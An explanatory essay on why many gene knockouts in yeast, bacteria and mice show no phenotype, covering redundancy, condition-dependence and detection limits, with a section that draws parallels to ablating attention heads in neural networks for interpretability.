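# Gene knockouts without a phenotype, and what they imply for ablating neural networks

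## Inferring what a part does by removing it

Baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, has about 6,000 genes, and deleting just one of them usually leaves the cell able to grow in the laboratory. A consortium of laboratories established this between 1998 and 2002 by deleting the genes one at a time. *The Yeast Deletion Collection* (Giaever and Nislow, 2014) puts the share of genes whose loss stopped growth at 18.7%. When mouse geneticists became able to remove chosen genes, they were surprised that many of the resulting animals looked healthy. *Beyond Mendel* (Tautz, Pallares and colleagues, 2026) describes the expectation that damage to a gene should visibly change the trait it governs, and calls the frequent failure of this expectation "a largely unresolved challenge".

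A gene is a stretch of DNA, and most of the genes discussed here carry the instructions for a protein, a large molecule that does a particular job in the cell, such as breaking down a sugar or forming a pore in a membrane. A phenotype is any observable trait of a cell or organism, such as its growth rate, its shape, or whether it survives. Geneticists judge a mutant's phenotype by comparing it with the wild type. The Mouse Genome Database's *Wild Type* entry defines this as the form that people consider normal and that is common in nature, but laboratories use the term more loosely for the unmodified strain from which the mutant came. The yeast project's wild type was S288c. The consortium used it because it had already been sequenced, although it forms spores badly.

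A knockout, or deletion, removes a gene permanently or inactivates it completely; *Knockout*, a glossary entry from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), covers both. A knockdown leaves the gene in place and reduces its product partly or temporarily. A gene is essential under given conditions if knocking it out kills the organism under those conditions. The conditions matter because a yeast cell, for example, may need a gene for making a nutrient only when the growth medium lacks that nutrient.

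A deletion that doesn't kill a mutant may still reduce its fitness, which in these experiments means how well it grows or reproduces compared with the wild type. The yeast consortium found an easy way to estimate fitness for many strains at once. Nearly every deletion strain carries a pair of barcodes, unique sequences 20 DNA letters long, where the gene used to be. An experimenter mixes the strains in roughly equal numbers, grows them together, extracts the DNA and measures how common each barcode has become. A strain that needed its missing gene grows slowly, so its barcodes become scarce. The result applies to one strain in one growth medium and may differ in another.

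### When something fails

Researchers use these methods to infer what a part does from what fails when they remove it. In the classical view that Tautz and colleagues describe, geneticists define a gene by the phenotype of its mutant, and they accept that they have the right gene only when restoring a working copy cures the defect. Restoring the gene guards against coincidence. About 6.5% of the diploid yeast strains that the consortium first produced carried a stray mutation elsewhere in the genome, and a geneticist could easily have blamed its effects on the missing gene.

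The inference has a positive form, in which something fails, and a null form, in which the experimenter detects no effect. The positive form is stronger evidence, but it supports less than people tend to infer from it. Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagined biologists who study radios by removing parts from working sets. One finds a wire whose removal stops the music. The wire leads to a long metal object, which the field names the Most Important Component. A student then finds a graphite object that also matters and shows that the radio can play without the metal one. Eventually somebody discovers a switch that determines which of the two the radio needs. Both objects are antennas, though nobody in the story knows it. Each removal gave a correct result, but the biologists still cannot repair a radio whose only fault is that its parts are out of tune.

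In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) disabled transistors one at a time in a complete simulation of an early processor, the type used in the Atari video game console, and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Removing certain others stopped only one game, which might suggest that there is a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call that conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out small operations such as adding binary digits, and one game happened to need a given operation to start while the others did not. A failure therefore shows that the system needed the part for that task under that test, but not what the part contributes.

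Another 1,565 transistor removals had no effect. The chip is deterministic, it cannot adapt to damage, and engineers know what every transistor on it is for, so a null result can occur without anything peculiar to living things. The test was also coarse, because a game that starts may still go wrong later.

### When nothing fails

Before interpreting a null result, the experimenter has to check that the part is gone. Roughly 1% of the first yeast transformants still had a normal copy of the gene, probably because all or part of a chromosome had duplicated, and the consortium discarded those strains. According to the NHGRI entry, altering a gene, as opposed to cutting it out, does not always destroy its function.

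If removing a part has no observed effect, there are four possible explanations. The part may have no function, or it may have a function that the test did not require. Another part may also perform the same function. Or the loss may have caused a change elsewhere that compensated for it.

The first descriptions of mice without tenascin-C, a protein that cells deposit in the material around them, reported no abnormalities. An article in *The Journal of Cell Biology*, *Gene knockouts of c-src, transforming growth factor beta 1, and tenascin* (1993), took such knockouts to suggest "superfluous, nonfunctional expression of proteins", meaning that cells can make a protein in places where it does nothing. *The tenascin-C knockout revisited* (Mackie and Tucker, 1999) listed defects in the mice. Their behavior and brain chemistry were abnormal, they repaired the junctions between nerve and muscle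 badly, and they recovered poorly from a kidney inflammation induced with snake venom. Their skin wounds healed with a normal structure, but their corneas did not heal properly after injury by suture. Many of these defects appeared only after experimenters had injured the animals or made them ill.

*Dedicated transcriptomics combined with power analysis lead to functional understanding of genes* records the question that the developmental biologist Lewis Wolpert routinely asked speakers who presented healthy-looking knockout mice: "But did you take it to the opera?" A single failed test can refute the claim that a gene has no function, but no number of passed tests can prove it, because the mouse might still fail a test that nobody has run. The claim may be true even so.

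*A Comparison of the Costs and Benefits of Bacterial Gene Expression* reports that 24% of the protein bacteria produce comes from 287 abundant proteins whose loss has no measurable effect on growth. Either the bacteria waste about a quarter of their protein production, or growth in the tested conditions is a poor guide to what these proteins do. In some cases, another protein makes up for the loss. The two most abundant of the 287, OmpF and OmpC, are both porins, which form channels through the cell's outer membrane. The cell presumably needs some porins to let nutrients in, but deleting either one alone has little effect.

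A mutant can look normal because another part was already covering for the lost one, or because the organism responded to the loss. On the covering account, OmpC was already letting nutrients through before anyone deleted OmpF. A response is a change that happens because of the deletion: other genes become more active, or, over many generations, mutations accumulate elsewhere in the genome and restore a sick strain to health. A geneticist learns about the wild type from a case of covering, but may learn more about the mutant from a response.

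A knockout can lack a phenotype for more than one reason at once. The bacterial proteins AhpC, KatE and KatG all break down hydrogen peroxide, a toxic by-product of metabolism that uses oxygen. Bacteria missing all three grow poorly when oxygen is present, but without oxygen even this triple loss would presumably have no visible effect. In that setting, AhpC's function is both duplicated by the other two proteins and unnecessary.

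Experimenters who get an unexpected null result often cannot tell which explanation is right. *Deletion of Ultraconserved Elements Yields Viable Mice* describes mice lacking four stretches of DNA that code for no protein but that evolution has preserved almost unchanged. The researchers expected a marked effect and found none. They suggested that their assays might have missed a defect, that a defect might appear only outside the laboratory or over a longer timescale, or that other regulatory sequences might serve the same function. All four stretches had switched on a gene in an earlier test, which counts against the idea that they do nothing.

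### Three parts: A, B and C

A small made-up device shows why single removals leave so much open. It has three parts, A, B and C, and its output works if C works and at least one of A and B works. In logical notation:

output = C AND (A OR B)

| Removed | Output |
|---|---|
| nothing | works |
| A | works |
| B | works |
| C | fails |
| A and B | fails |
| C and either of the others | fails |

An experimenter who removes one part at a time sees only the first four rows. C is necessary, while A and B each look dispensable. The device stops when A and B are both removed, but this experimenter would naturally and wrongly conclude that only C contributes.

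But other devices produce the same four rows. In one, the output depends on C alone, and A and B are not connected to anything. In another, A and B matter only in a condition that the experimenter never tried. In a third, A performs the function and B is inactive until the loss of A switches it on. These correspond to the readings of a null result, and no number of single removals under the one condition will tell them apart. Removing A and B together narrows the possibilities. If the output survives, the two parts either play no role in it or play one only in conditions the experimenter did not test. If it fails, B either was a backup for A all along or became one when A was removed. To separate those last two cases, the experimenter has to examine B itself before and after removing A.

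*Reverse-genetics studies of lncRNAs* gives an example from mice, the related genes *Snx1* and *Snx2*. Mice lacking only one of them are viable and fertile, but mice lacking both die as embryos. In the device, Shapley values, a tool from cooperative game theory, are one way to divide credit for the output among the three parts. Philosophers disagree over whether A counts as a cause of an output that persists when A is removed.

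### Ablation in artificial neural networks

Researchers who study how language models work use the same inference. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the method as removing a component, measuring the change in performance and inferring whether the task depends on it. They also report that an earlier team tested the 144 attention heads of the language model BERT one by one and found that most contributed little, a result similar to gene knockouts without a phenotype.

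A language model computes in a sequence of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which work in parallel. Each head carries information from some positions in the text to others and adds its output, a list of numbers, to a running total that later layers use as input. At the end, the model gives every possible next word a score called a logit, and a higher logit makes the word more probable. Given "The Colosseum is in", a good model gives "Rome" a high logit. Ablating a head means overwriting its output while the model runs and seeing how the logits change.

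Something has to go in the place of the old output, and there are three common choices. Write the head's output on an input x as a constant part plus a part that varies:

h(x) = μ + δ(x)

A head's output on input x can be written as h(x) = μ + δ(x), where μ is its average output over many inputs and δ(x) is its departure from that average on x. Zero ablation replaces h(x) with zeros, which removes both terms. Mean ablation replaces h(x) with μ, which removes only δ(x). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), for instance, computes a separate average for each position in the text, using 20,000 samples. Resample ablation replaces h(x) with h(x′), the head's output on some other input x′, which keeps μ but replaces δ(x) with δ(x′).

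Zero ablation looks closest to a knockout, but as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives an example from the researcher Neel Nanda, in which a head adds 100 to the running total whatever the input, and later layers have learned to rely on it. Zeroing the head may wreck the model, even though the head passes on no information about the text. Mean ablation keeps the 100, so it correctly shows that nothing of interest has been lost.

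The same work applied mean ablation to the first-layer heads of its own model, and the mean squared error doubled from 0.0001 to 0.0002. It concluded that those heads hardly depend on their inputs and matter less. The error is still tiny, but mean ablation keeps each head's average output, so the result cannot show that the model would work without the heads.

Resampling can test more narrowly how a model handles a single fact. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) suggests replacing activations from "The Colosseum is in" with activations from "The Louvre is in". Both prompts are English text about a landmark's location and differ only in the landmark, so any effect on the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" reflects how the model handles that fact. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers mean and resample ablation for this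 reason, and because both keep the model's activations closer to their usual range.

Zero ablation still has its uses. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) zeroed heads because the versions of mean ablation that were practical to run often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It treated a large effect only as evidence that the heads were necessary under complete removal.

Researchers can also do the reverse, running the network on a corrupted input and restoring one component at a time to its normal value. Heimersheim and Nanda work through the simplest cases, which involve two components. If the output depends on both, removing either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not recover it. If either one is enough, the output is unchanged when one is removed and recovers when one is restored. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reaches the same result for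 the case where both are necessary, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes running both procedures and combining the results.

The device with A, B and C is harder because it mixes the two cases. If all three parts are broken, restoring any one of them produces no output, because the device needs C and at least one of A and B. Restoring A or B has an effect only if C is working throughout.

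## How many deletions show no effect, and how that depends on the test

The consortium deleted a yeast gene by replacing it with a piece of DNA called a cassette. The cassette contained a gene that makes yeast resistant to the drug geneticin, with a barcode on each side, and its two ends matched the DNA on either side of the target gene. Yeast cells can exchange matching stretches of DNA, so some of the cells that took up the cassette swapped it for the target gene. Geneticin then killed the cells without a cassette. The researchers had five tests to confirm that the cassette was in the right place and the old gene was gone, and accepted a strain that passed three.

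Yeast can live with one set of chromosomes (haploid) or two (diploid). The consortium deleted one of the two copies of a gene in a diploid, which nearly always survives on the other copy, and then had the cells form haploid spores. Half of the spores lack the gene. If none of the spores lacking it can grow on rich medium (yeast extract, digested protein and glucose), the gene is essential in that medium.

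In 2002 Giaever, Chu and colleagues reported in *Functional Profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae Genome* that the consortium had deleted 5,916 genes, 96.5% of those it attempted, and that 1,105 of them (18.7%) were essential. Geneticists had previously known only 57% of those 1,105 to be essential. The share was similar in the consortium's first report, *Functional characterization of the S. cerevisiae genome by gene deletion* (1999), in which 356 of the first 2,026 genes were essential.

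The collection leaves out genes that closely resemble another gene, because the researchers needed short DNA sequences that occur only once in the genome to aim a cassette. The genes for the main pumps that expel sodium from yeast cells are missing for this reason, so salt tests on the collection can't reveal what those pumps do. The omission matters for null results because one would expect genes with a near-copy to be the easiest to delete without harm. But the consortium removed only 96 of 6,227 predicted genes from its list on these grounds, too few to change the overall percentage much.

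### Measuring how badly a strain grows

Survival is a crude measure, and the barcodes allow a finer one. Suppose a strain grows at a fraction w of the normal rate. By the time normal cells have doubled n times, the strain has doubled only wn times, so its share of the mixed culture has fallen to about

2^(−n(1 − w))

of what it was. Giaever and colleagues sampled their cultures after 5 and 15 generations. At 15 generations the formula gives:

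| Growth rate, compared with normal | Share of the culture, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

A strain with a serious defect nearly disappears, while one that grows 1% slower than normal loses a tenth of its share, which is easy to mistake for measurement error. In the consortium's calibration, strains growing at 80%, 65% and 50% of the normal rate fell behind by factors of about 3, 10 and 20 after roughly ten generations. The formula predicts 4, 11 and 32, so the barcode readings understated the worst defects.

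On rich medium, about 15% of the viable strains with both copies deleted grew slowly, at 12% to 90% of the normal rate. Counting these and the essential genes, roughly 31% of all deletions had a detectable effect and 69% did not. Many of the slow growers lacked a gene for part of the ribosome, which makes proteins, or for the mitochondria, which extract energy from food. Giaever and colleagues thought this unsurprising, since cells growing at full speed need a lot of both.

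They then grew the pool under six other conditions: high salt, high sorbitol (a sugar alcohol), galactose in place of glucose, alkaline medium, minimal medium with most amino acids missing, and the antifungal drug nystatin. New defects appeared under all six. The salt test identified 62 sensitive strains, 47 of them new, although two earlier genome-wide searches had looked for salt-sensitive strains. The alkaline medium slowed the growth of 128 strains, 100 of which were sensitive only to alkali. Even for galactose, whose use by yeast is one of the best-studied processes in genetics, the screen found ten genes not previously known to matter.

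Researchers have also examined traits other than growth. Under the microscope, 673 of 4,401 deletion strains, about 15%, had cells of an abnormal shape or size, such as elongated, pointed or clumped cells. Giaever and Nislow recount that another group looked only at where on its surface each cell buds, and found 127 strains with an altered pattern. Most of the missing genes already had names and known roles, but few people had connected them with budding.

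The count also depends on how large a difference researchers treat as a defect. *Analysis Procedure*, a supplement to the 2002 paper, explains that the researchers estimated how likely a strain's barcode readings would be if it were growing normally, and took the negative logarithm as a "fitness defect score". They called a defect when the score exceeded 20 in both 5-generation experiments and 100 in both 15-generation experiments. Taken literally, a score of 100 means a likelihood of e^(−100), which no experiment of this kind could justify. The score is better understood as a ranking, and the researchers set the cutoffs by comparing scores with effects they already knew to be real.

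### Other organisms

Researchers who surveyed other organisms counted different things as an effect, so their percentages are hard to compare with those for yeast. The main resource for the bacterium *E. coli* is the Keio collection of deletions, published in 2006. A 2003 survey of the nematode worm *C. elegans* used RNA interference, in which the experimenter supplies RNA that makes cells destroy the messenger RNA copied from a gene. Several groups published screens of human cell lines in 2015. In 2016 the International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium, which aims to knock out every protein-coding gene in the mouse, reported on its first 1,751 genes.

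| Organism | Method | What counted as an effect | Genes with an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | Deletion | No living mutant on rich medium | 303 of 4,288 (7%) |
| Worm | Knockdown | Death, sterility, slow growth, or a visible change in body or movement | 1,722 of about 16,700 (10%) |
| Human cell lines | Gene disruption, by DNA cutting or random insertion | Mutant cells become scarcer in culture | About 2,000 of 18,000 (11%) |
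| Mouse | Knockout | No live pups lacking the gene (410), or too few (198) | 608 of 1,751 (35%) |

The worm survey counted the widest range of traits in the table and still found few effects. It used RNA interference, a knockdown method that can leave enough of the gene's product for the worm to live on and that works poorly in the worm's nerve cells. The mouse has the highest percentage of deletions with an effect by far, even though the test counted only survival to birth and shortly after. A mutant mouse has many more ways to fail than a human cell in a dish, because the mouse has to build a whole body from one cell and the human cell only has to divide. A gene needed for making an eye or a kidney would appear dispensable in the dish.

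The mouse consortium also examines the mutants that survive. *International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium Portal* (Wilson, Bülbül Ataç and colleagues, 2025) describes a release covering 9,277 genes and 9,994 mutant lines, with animals tested in 16 categories, from anatomy to blood chemistry. The release lists 113,803 significant phenotypes, or about twelve per gene. That average is a poor guide to the typical gene, because one mutant may be abnormal in dozens of tests and another in none. The consortium recognises a category of "viable with no phenotype". Only 4,695 of the phenotypes come from mice in middle or old age, probably because the project tests far fewer animals at those ages. It is therefore likely to miss defects that develop slowly.

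A phenotype here means a statistically significant difference between mutants and normal mice kept at the same centre. *Systematic Ocular Phenotyping of Knockout Mouse Lines*, which uses the consortium's data to look for eye disease, gives the threshold as P < 0.0001 and the usual group size as at least seven females and seven males. The strict threshold is reasonable, since the consortium runs so many tests that a looser one would produce many false positives. But with 14 mutants, plentiful controls and an effect that is the same in both sexes, a standard power calculation shows that a trait must shift by about one and a quarter standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected. A shift of that size in men's height would be about nine centimetres. A knockout that made every mouse slightly weaker or more anxious would usually be recorded as normal.

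### Testing more conditions

Early evidence from yeast suggested that many missing phenotypes appear under the right test. Before the deletion project, Smith, Chou and colleagues, in *Functional Analysis of the Genes of Yeast Chromosome V by Genetic Footprinting* (1996), disrupted genes at random by letting a mobile piece of DNA insert itself into them, then tracked which disruptions disappeared from a growing population. Disrupting 157 of the 268 genes tested (59%) reduced fitness in at least one of seven selection procedures.

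The largest attempt was published in 2008, and Hillenmeyer, Ericson and colleagues reanalyzed its data in *Systematic analysis of genome-wide fitness data in yeast reveals novel gene function* (2010). The group had grown the pooled deletion strains with several hundred different chemicals and in other stressful environments, for a total of 1,144 assays. Some assays used strains missing both copies of a non-essential gene, and others used strains missing one copy of any gene, including the essential ones. The researchers compared each strain's barcode signal under stress with its signal in untreated cultures, and they counted an effect when the difference was larger than ordinary variation between untreated cultures would explain. By this standard, 97% of gene deletions had a measurable growth phenotype, and the group suggested that nearly every yeast gene is needed for optimal growth in at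 least one condition.

An earlier compilation of yeast screens covered 31 conditions and counted only large contributions to fitness, which it found for "at least 20%" of the apparently non-essential genes. The 97% figure is higher partly because it comes from more conditions and partly because it includes smaller effects.

Chance also produces apparent effects when a researcher tests each strain hundreds of times and counts a single hit as an effect. Suppose an assay wrongly flags a harmless deletion one time in a hundred. Over 400 independent assays, the probability of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99^400, or about 98%. At one false flag in a thousand, it is still 33%. An effect in "at least one condition" is therefore a weak standard, and it gets weaker with every condition added. This calculation doesn't show that the real figure is an artefact, because the errors of real assays are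 less uniform and less independent than it assumes.

In *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome*, Turco, Chang and colleagues (2023) put 14,495 published screens of the deletion collection on one scale, measuring how far each mutant lay from the most typical mutant in the same screen. They counted anything beyond three standard deviations as a strong phenotype. Virtually every gene had at least one, which they took to support the idea that no gene is truly dispensable. However, the typical gene had a strong phenotype in only 0.6% of the screens that included it, and the bottom tenth of genes in fewer than 0.3%. If the measurements followed a bell curve, noise alone would put about 0.27% of them beyond three standard deviations. Real screens don't follow a bell curve exactly, so the comparison is rough, but the genes with the fewest strong phenotypes have about as many as noise could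 produce. The genes with the most had them in up to 31% of screens.

Whether screens agree on which deletions have an effect is a better guide than how many deletions show one. Turco and colleagues compared eight independent screens for growth on glycerol, which yeast can use only by respiring, so the test identifies genes needed for respiration. On average, 71% of the mutants that failed in any one screen also failed in at least five of the eight. Agreement was worse across 164 pairs of screens that had tested the same phenotype in similar conditions. Only 30% of the pairs gave closely similar results gene by gene, though 48% were similar when compared by groups of related genes. Agreement was higher for two screens from one laboratory (68%) than for screens from different laboratories (39%).

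A few genes have been studied individually. *Biochemical and genetic analysis of Ecm14, a conserved fungal pseudopeptidase* examines a yeast protein that resembles a protein-cutting enzyme. The 2008 data linked the loss of its gene to a long list of chemicals. The researchers retested seven of these on the deletion strain by itself and saw a small, reproducible effect with only lithium chloride. An older screen had reported that the strain was sensitive to a dye that binds the cell wall, but one laboratory's copy of the strain was slightly sensitive to the dye and another laboratory's copy was not. This is only one gene, and pooled competition may detect defects too small to see when a strain grows alone, but an entry in a table of 1,144 assays does not establish a fact about a gene.

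### A phenotype in a condition and a function for it

When deleting a gene has a real and repeatable effect in some condition, the gene's function is sometimes to cope with that condition. In 2010, Hillenmeyer and colleagues analyzed protein complexes, groups of proteins that work as a unit, and called a complex essential in a condition if at least 80% of its members were significantly sensitive there. In the presence of cisplatin, a drug that damages DNA, the essential complexes included several that repair DNA. About 40% of the conditions had more essential complexes than expected by chance. This evidence is much stronger than a hit for one gene, because noise is unlikely to affect most members of the same complex at once, and the function of the complex explains the result.

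In other cases the link is indirect. Turco and colleagues found that yeast mutants unable to make the amino acid tryptophan, or the precursor it comes from, were sensitive to 1,138 different chemicals, including haloperidol, a drug for schizophrenia. Cells can make tryptophan or import it from the medium, and Turco and colleagues concluded that the chemicals interfere with its import or use, directly or indirectly. This harms cells that can't make their own. The function of the genes is to make tryptophan, and the chemicals only make the cell depend on that function. Mutants lacking genes for moving material around the cell in small membrane sacs are also sensitive to a long and varied list of chemicals, perhaps because many kinds of chemical stress increase the need for that transport.

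A deletion can also damage something besides its target. In the 2002 experiments, the strain without the predicted gene *YDL023c* grew poorly in high salt and sorbitol. But *YDL023c* overlaps *GPD1*, a gene for making glycerol, which yeast accumulates to avoid losing water. Giaever and colleagues concluded that the deletion had disrupted *GPD1*, and that the result did not show whether *YDL023c* has a function. Yeast genes lie so close together that deleting one can also disrupt a neighbor that doesn't overlap it.

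Researchers can't infer whether cells need a gene in a given condition from whether the gene is active there, or the reverse. Giaever and colleagues compared the two in yeast under four conditions and were surprised by the results. Of the genes that became significantly more active in galactose, fewer than 7% were needed for optimal growth there. The share was 3.0% in alkaline medium, 0.88% in high salt and 0.34% in sorbitol. Many genes that were needed did not become more active. Part of the reason may be that cells respond to stress by activating a broad set of genes, only a few of which help with that particular stress. Giaever and colleagues also mentioned that yeast has many duplicated genes, which could compensate for each other's loss.

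### Costs too small for the laboratory to see

Thatcher, Shaw and Dickinson (1998), in *Marginal fitness contributions of nonessential genes in yeast*, argued that a gene that has stayed intact for a long time must be doing something useful. Every gene mutates from time to time, and most mutations with a large effect break the gene. If losing the gene did no harm, broken copies could spread, and the gene would eventually decay into a useless remnant. The paper suggested that standard methods could overlook a gene's contribution because the gene might matter only in environments that laboratories had not reproduced, or because it might add only a little to fitness even in ordinary conditions.

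They tested the second idea by growing a random set of mutants with disrupted genes, each in direct competition with the strain it came from. A substantial majority of the mutants with no obvious defect were at a significant disadvantage, even on rich medium under routine laboratory conditions. Many mutants in that experiment had therefore seemed to have no phenotype only because less sensitive tests had missed it.

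Direct competition is sensitive because small differences add up over generations. Let s be the fraction by which the mutant falls behind the normal strain in each generation. After t generations, the ratio of mutant to normal cells is about e^(−st) times its starting value. If s is 1%, the ratio drops by 14% in 15 generations and by 63% in 100. Experimenters can therefore detect smaller differences by running the competition for longer, although new mutations arise in both strains and eventually spoil the comparison. The best methods that Giaever and Nislow describe could reliably detect differences of 1%, and another set of competitions reached about 0.5%.

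Natural selection has far longer. If a lost gene costs its owner one part in ten thousand per generation, the mutant's share shrinks by 0.15% over a 15-generation experiment, which no laboratory could notice. After about 7,000 generations the ratio of mutant to normal cells has halved. Against this slow pressure works chance, because in any finite population some lineages die out and others spread for no reason connected with fitness. Population genetics has a formula, which goes back to Motoo Kimura, for how the two forces balance. In a haploid population of constant effective size N, a mutation with a small cost s spreads to every member with a probability of

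2Ns / (e^(2Ns) − 1)

compared with a mutation that has no cost. Take a population of ten million. At a cost of one in a hundred million, the ratio is 0.9, so selection barely matters and the gene can decay. At a cost of one in a million, the ratio is about 4 × 10^(−8), and broken copies practically never take over. That cost is several thousand times smaller than the smallest difference an experimenter could detect. Selection therefore keeps a great many genes whose loss would look harmless in any experiment that anyone could run.

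The two explanations that Thatcher and colleagues separated can both apply to the same gene. A gene that improves growth by 10% in a condition that cells meet in one generation out of a thousand improves it by 0.01% on average. An experimenter would see the effect within a day in that condition, but would see nothing in any other.

But the argument from decay applies only to genes that have been around long enough to decay, and a gene that lost its use recently would still look intact. It also assumes that the deleted DNA was a gene. The consortium worked from a list of DNA stretches that could in principle encode a protein of at least 100 amino acids, and some of these probably never do. About 62% of the 215 it failed to delete were doubtful in this sense, and there is no reason to think that all the doubtful ones were in that group. Selection also can't preserve a gene for a job that a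 perfect copy would do just as well. Even when a gene has been preserved, this shows only that losing it is harmful in some circumstances. According to Tautz and colleagues, how well evolution has conserved a gene is not a strong predictor of what happens when it is knocked out.

If some genes were useless, yeast might do better without them, because making an unneeded protein uses energy and material. The competitions that could detect a 0.5% difference covered all the non-essential deletions, in a rich medium where the most genes should be superfluous. The researchers found no beneficial deletion. That fits the view that few genes are useless, but it could also mean that the benefit of losing a useless gene is below 0.5%.

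### Essential in one setting and not in another

Whether a gene is essential also depends on the test. Yeast cells without the gene *PKC1* have weak walls and burst in ordinary medium, so the gene counts as essential. Adding sorbitol to the medium draws water out of the cells, which lowers the pressure on the wall and lets the mutant grow. It is more common for cells to do without a gene on rich medium but need it in other conditions.

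Some mutants show a growth defect only on rich medium. Giaever and Nislow describe a screen of strains that had lost one of their two copies of a gene. On rich medium, the loss caused a growth defect for about 3% of genes, more than half of which had to do with ribosomes. Many of these defects disappeared on minimal medium. All strains grow more slowly there, so a cell can apparently manage with half its usual supply of ribosomal protein.

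The result also depends on how experimenters handle and test the strains. Two large groups screened the same kind of pooled collection with chemicals, but one first let the pool grow overnight for about 16 hours. That group could detect roughly 300 fewer of the strains lacking both copies of a gene, because slow growers had dropped out before the experiment began. It therefore couldn't measure the chemical sensitivities of those strains, even though they had known defects. Three groups looked for genes needed for respiration by examining colonies on plates, and only about half of the genes in each list were common to all three. A competition with barcodes had found all of the shared genes and about 300 others, which were strongly enriched for roles in respiration, so the colony screens had evidently missed many real effects.

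Whether a deletion shows an effect also depends on the strain. Researchers deleted the genes of a second laboratory yeast, Σ1278b, and compared the results with those for S288c, a closely related strain of the same species. They found that 57 of about 5,100 genes were essential in one strain and not in the other. Some of these differences come from several other genes that vary between the strains, and others from the DNA in the mitochondria or from viruses that live in yeast cells. Only about 1% of genes differed in this most extreme phenotype, but the strain matters a good deal more for milder effects. When another team grew deletion collections made in four different strains under 38 conditions, on average between 16% and 42% of the links between a gene and a condition changed from one strain to another.

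So "non-essential" means "not needed by this strain, in this medium, as far as this assay could detect". The same qualification applies to much of what biologists know about yeast genes, since 76% of the annotations come from one genotype, the one in the original collection. That strain was an odd choice of normal cell in some respects, because its builders had disabled several genes for making nutrients to use them as markers, and it needs histidine, leucine and uracil in its medium. Giaever and Nislow list a growing number of experiments in which this affected the outcome, and even on rich medium such strains can produce less cell mass. Other researchers have since restored the missing genes and made new versions of the collection. The mouse consortium has no equivalent yet, because it makes all its knockouts in a single inbred strain, C57BL/6N.

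## Redundancy between duplicate genes

A cell that loses a gene may have another gene much like it. Redundancy means that identical or closely similar parts perform the same function, and for two genes it has an exact form. Write w for fitness in some condition. Genes A and B are redundant in that condition if

w(A deleted) = w(B deleted) = w(wild type), but w(both deleted) < w(wild type)

Two duplicate genes are redundant if deleting either one alone does no harm but deleting both does. Requiring harm from the double deletion excludes pairs in which neither gene matters. The redundancy is full if this pattern holds in every condition the organism meets. It is partial if the pattern holds only in some conditions, or if each single deletion does a little harm compared with deleting both.

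Redundant gene pairs arise when a stretch of DNA is accidentally duplicated. Chromosomes sometimes misalign as they exchange matching stretches, so one ends up with two copies of a gene and the other with none. Occasionally a cell doubles its whole genome, as an ancestor of baker's yeast did roughly 100 million years ago. The copies, called paralogues, usually start out identical, including the DNA that controls when they are active, and then mutate separately. *The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast* describes full redundancy as a short-lived state that usually ends when mutations disable one copy. When both copies survive, they have usually divided the original gene's functions between them or acquired new ones.

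Suppose a gene that works in liver and muscle is duplicated into copies A and B, and A then loses the control DNA for liver. Deleting A does no harm, because B still works in both tissues, but deleting B damages the liver. At this stage, the backup works in only one direction. If B later loses its activity in muscle, each gene becomes necessary in its own tissue and the redundancy is gone.

### MyoD and Myf5

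The mouse muscle genes MyoD and Myf5 illustrate this. Both encode transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA and switch other genes on or off. Forcing connective-tissue cells to make MyoD turns them into muscle cells. According to Arnold and Braun (1996), in *Targeted inactivation of myogenic factor genes reveals their role during mouse myogenesis*, this made MyoD look like the "master regulator" of muscle until researchers found three relatives that could do the same: Myf5, myogenin and Mrf4. The four proteins share a DNA-binding region but little else.

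*Inactivation of MyoD in mice leads to up-regulation of the myogenic HLH* (Rudnicki, Braun and colleagues, 1992) reports that mice without MyoD were viable and fertile, and that their muscles looked normal under the microscope. These mice had more Myf5 messenger RNA than usual. Myf5 normally becomes much less active once MyoD switches on, so Rudnicki and colleagues suggested that MyoD represses it. Mice missing only one of their two copies of MyoD also had extra Myf5 messenger RNA, though less than mice missing both, as expected if MyoD represses Myf5 in proportion to its own amount.

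In normal mouse embryos, Myf5 becomes active on about day 8 and MyoD on about day 10.5. In mutants without Myf5, the first muscle cells of the trunk appeared late, on day 10.5. Their muscles then developed normally and were indistinguishable from wild-type muscle at birth, but the pups had incomplete ribs, could not breathe, and died.

Rudnicki, Schnegelsberg and colleagues (1993), in *MyoD or Myf-5 is required for the formation of skeletal muscle*, crossed the two mutants. The pups that lacked both genes were born alive but could not move and soon died. They had no detectable messenger RNA specific to skeletal muscle. As with parts A and B of the device in the first section, either gene alone was enough to make muscle, but losing both was fatal.

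The two single knockouts seem to have been rescued in different ways. In mice without Myf5, MyoD turned on at its usual time and drove muscle formation. In mice without MyoD, Myf5 stayed active longer and at a higher level, which Arnold and Braun thought might explain the normal muscles. The experiments do not show that this increase was necessary. Testing that would require keeping Myf5 at its normal level in mice without MyoD.

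Later work complicated the story, because Myf5 lies next to Mrf4 on the chromosome. *Myf-5 Revisited* (Kaul, Köster and colleagues, 2000) described two new strains without Myf5. Early muscle formation failed again, but the ribs were normal, so the original rib defect was probably a side effect of how the first knockout had disturbed the neighboring gene. Institut Pasteur's *Stem Cells and Skeletar Muscle* (2004) reported that the technique used in the earlier double knockout had also suppressed Mrf4, and that three genes, not two, direct cells to become muscle. Mice that lack MyoD and Myf5 but keep Mrf4 working do form some muscle. However, according to *Different autonomous myogenic cell populations*, muscle formation at the fetal stage was still severely compromised in those mice, and other new double mutants had almost no skeletal muscle at birth.

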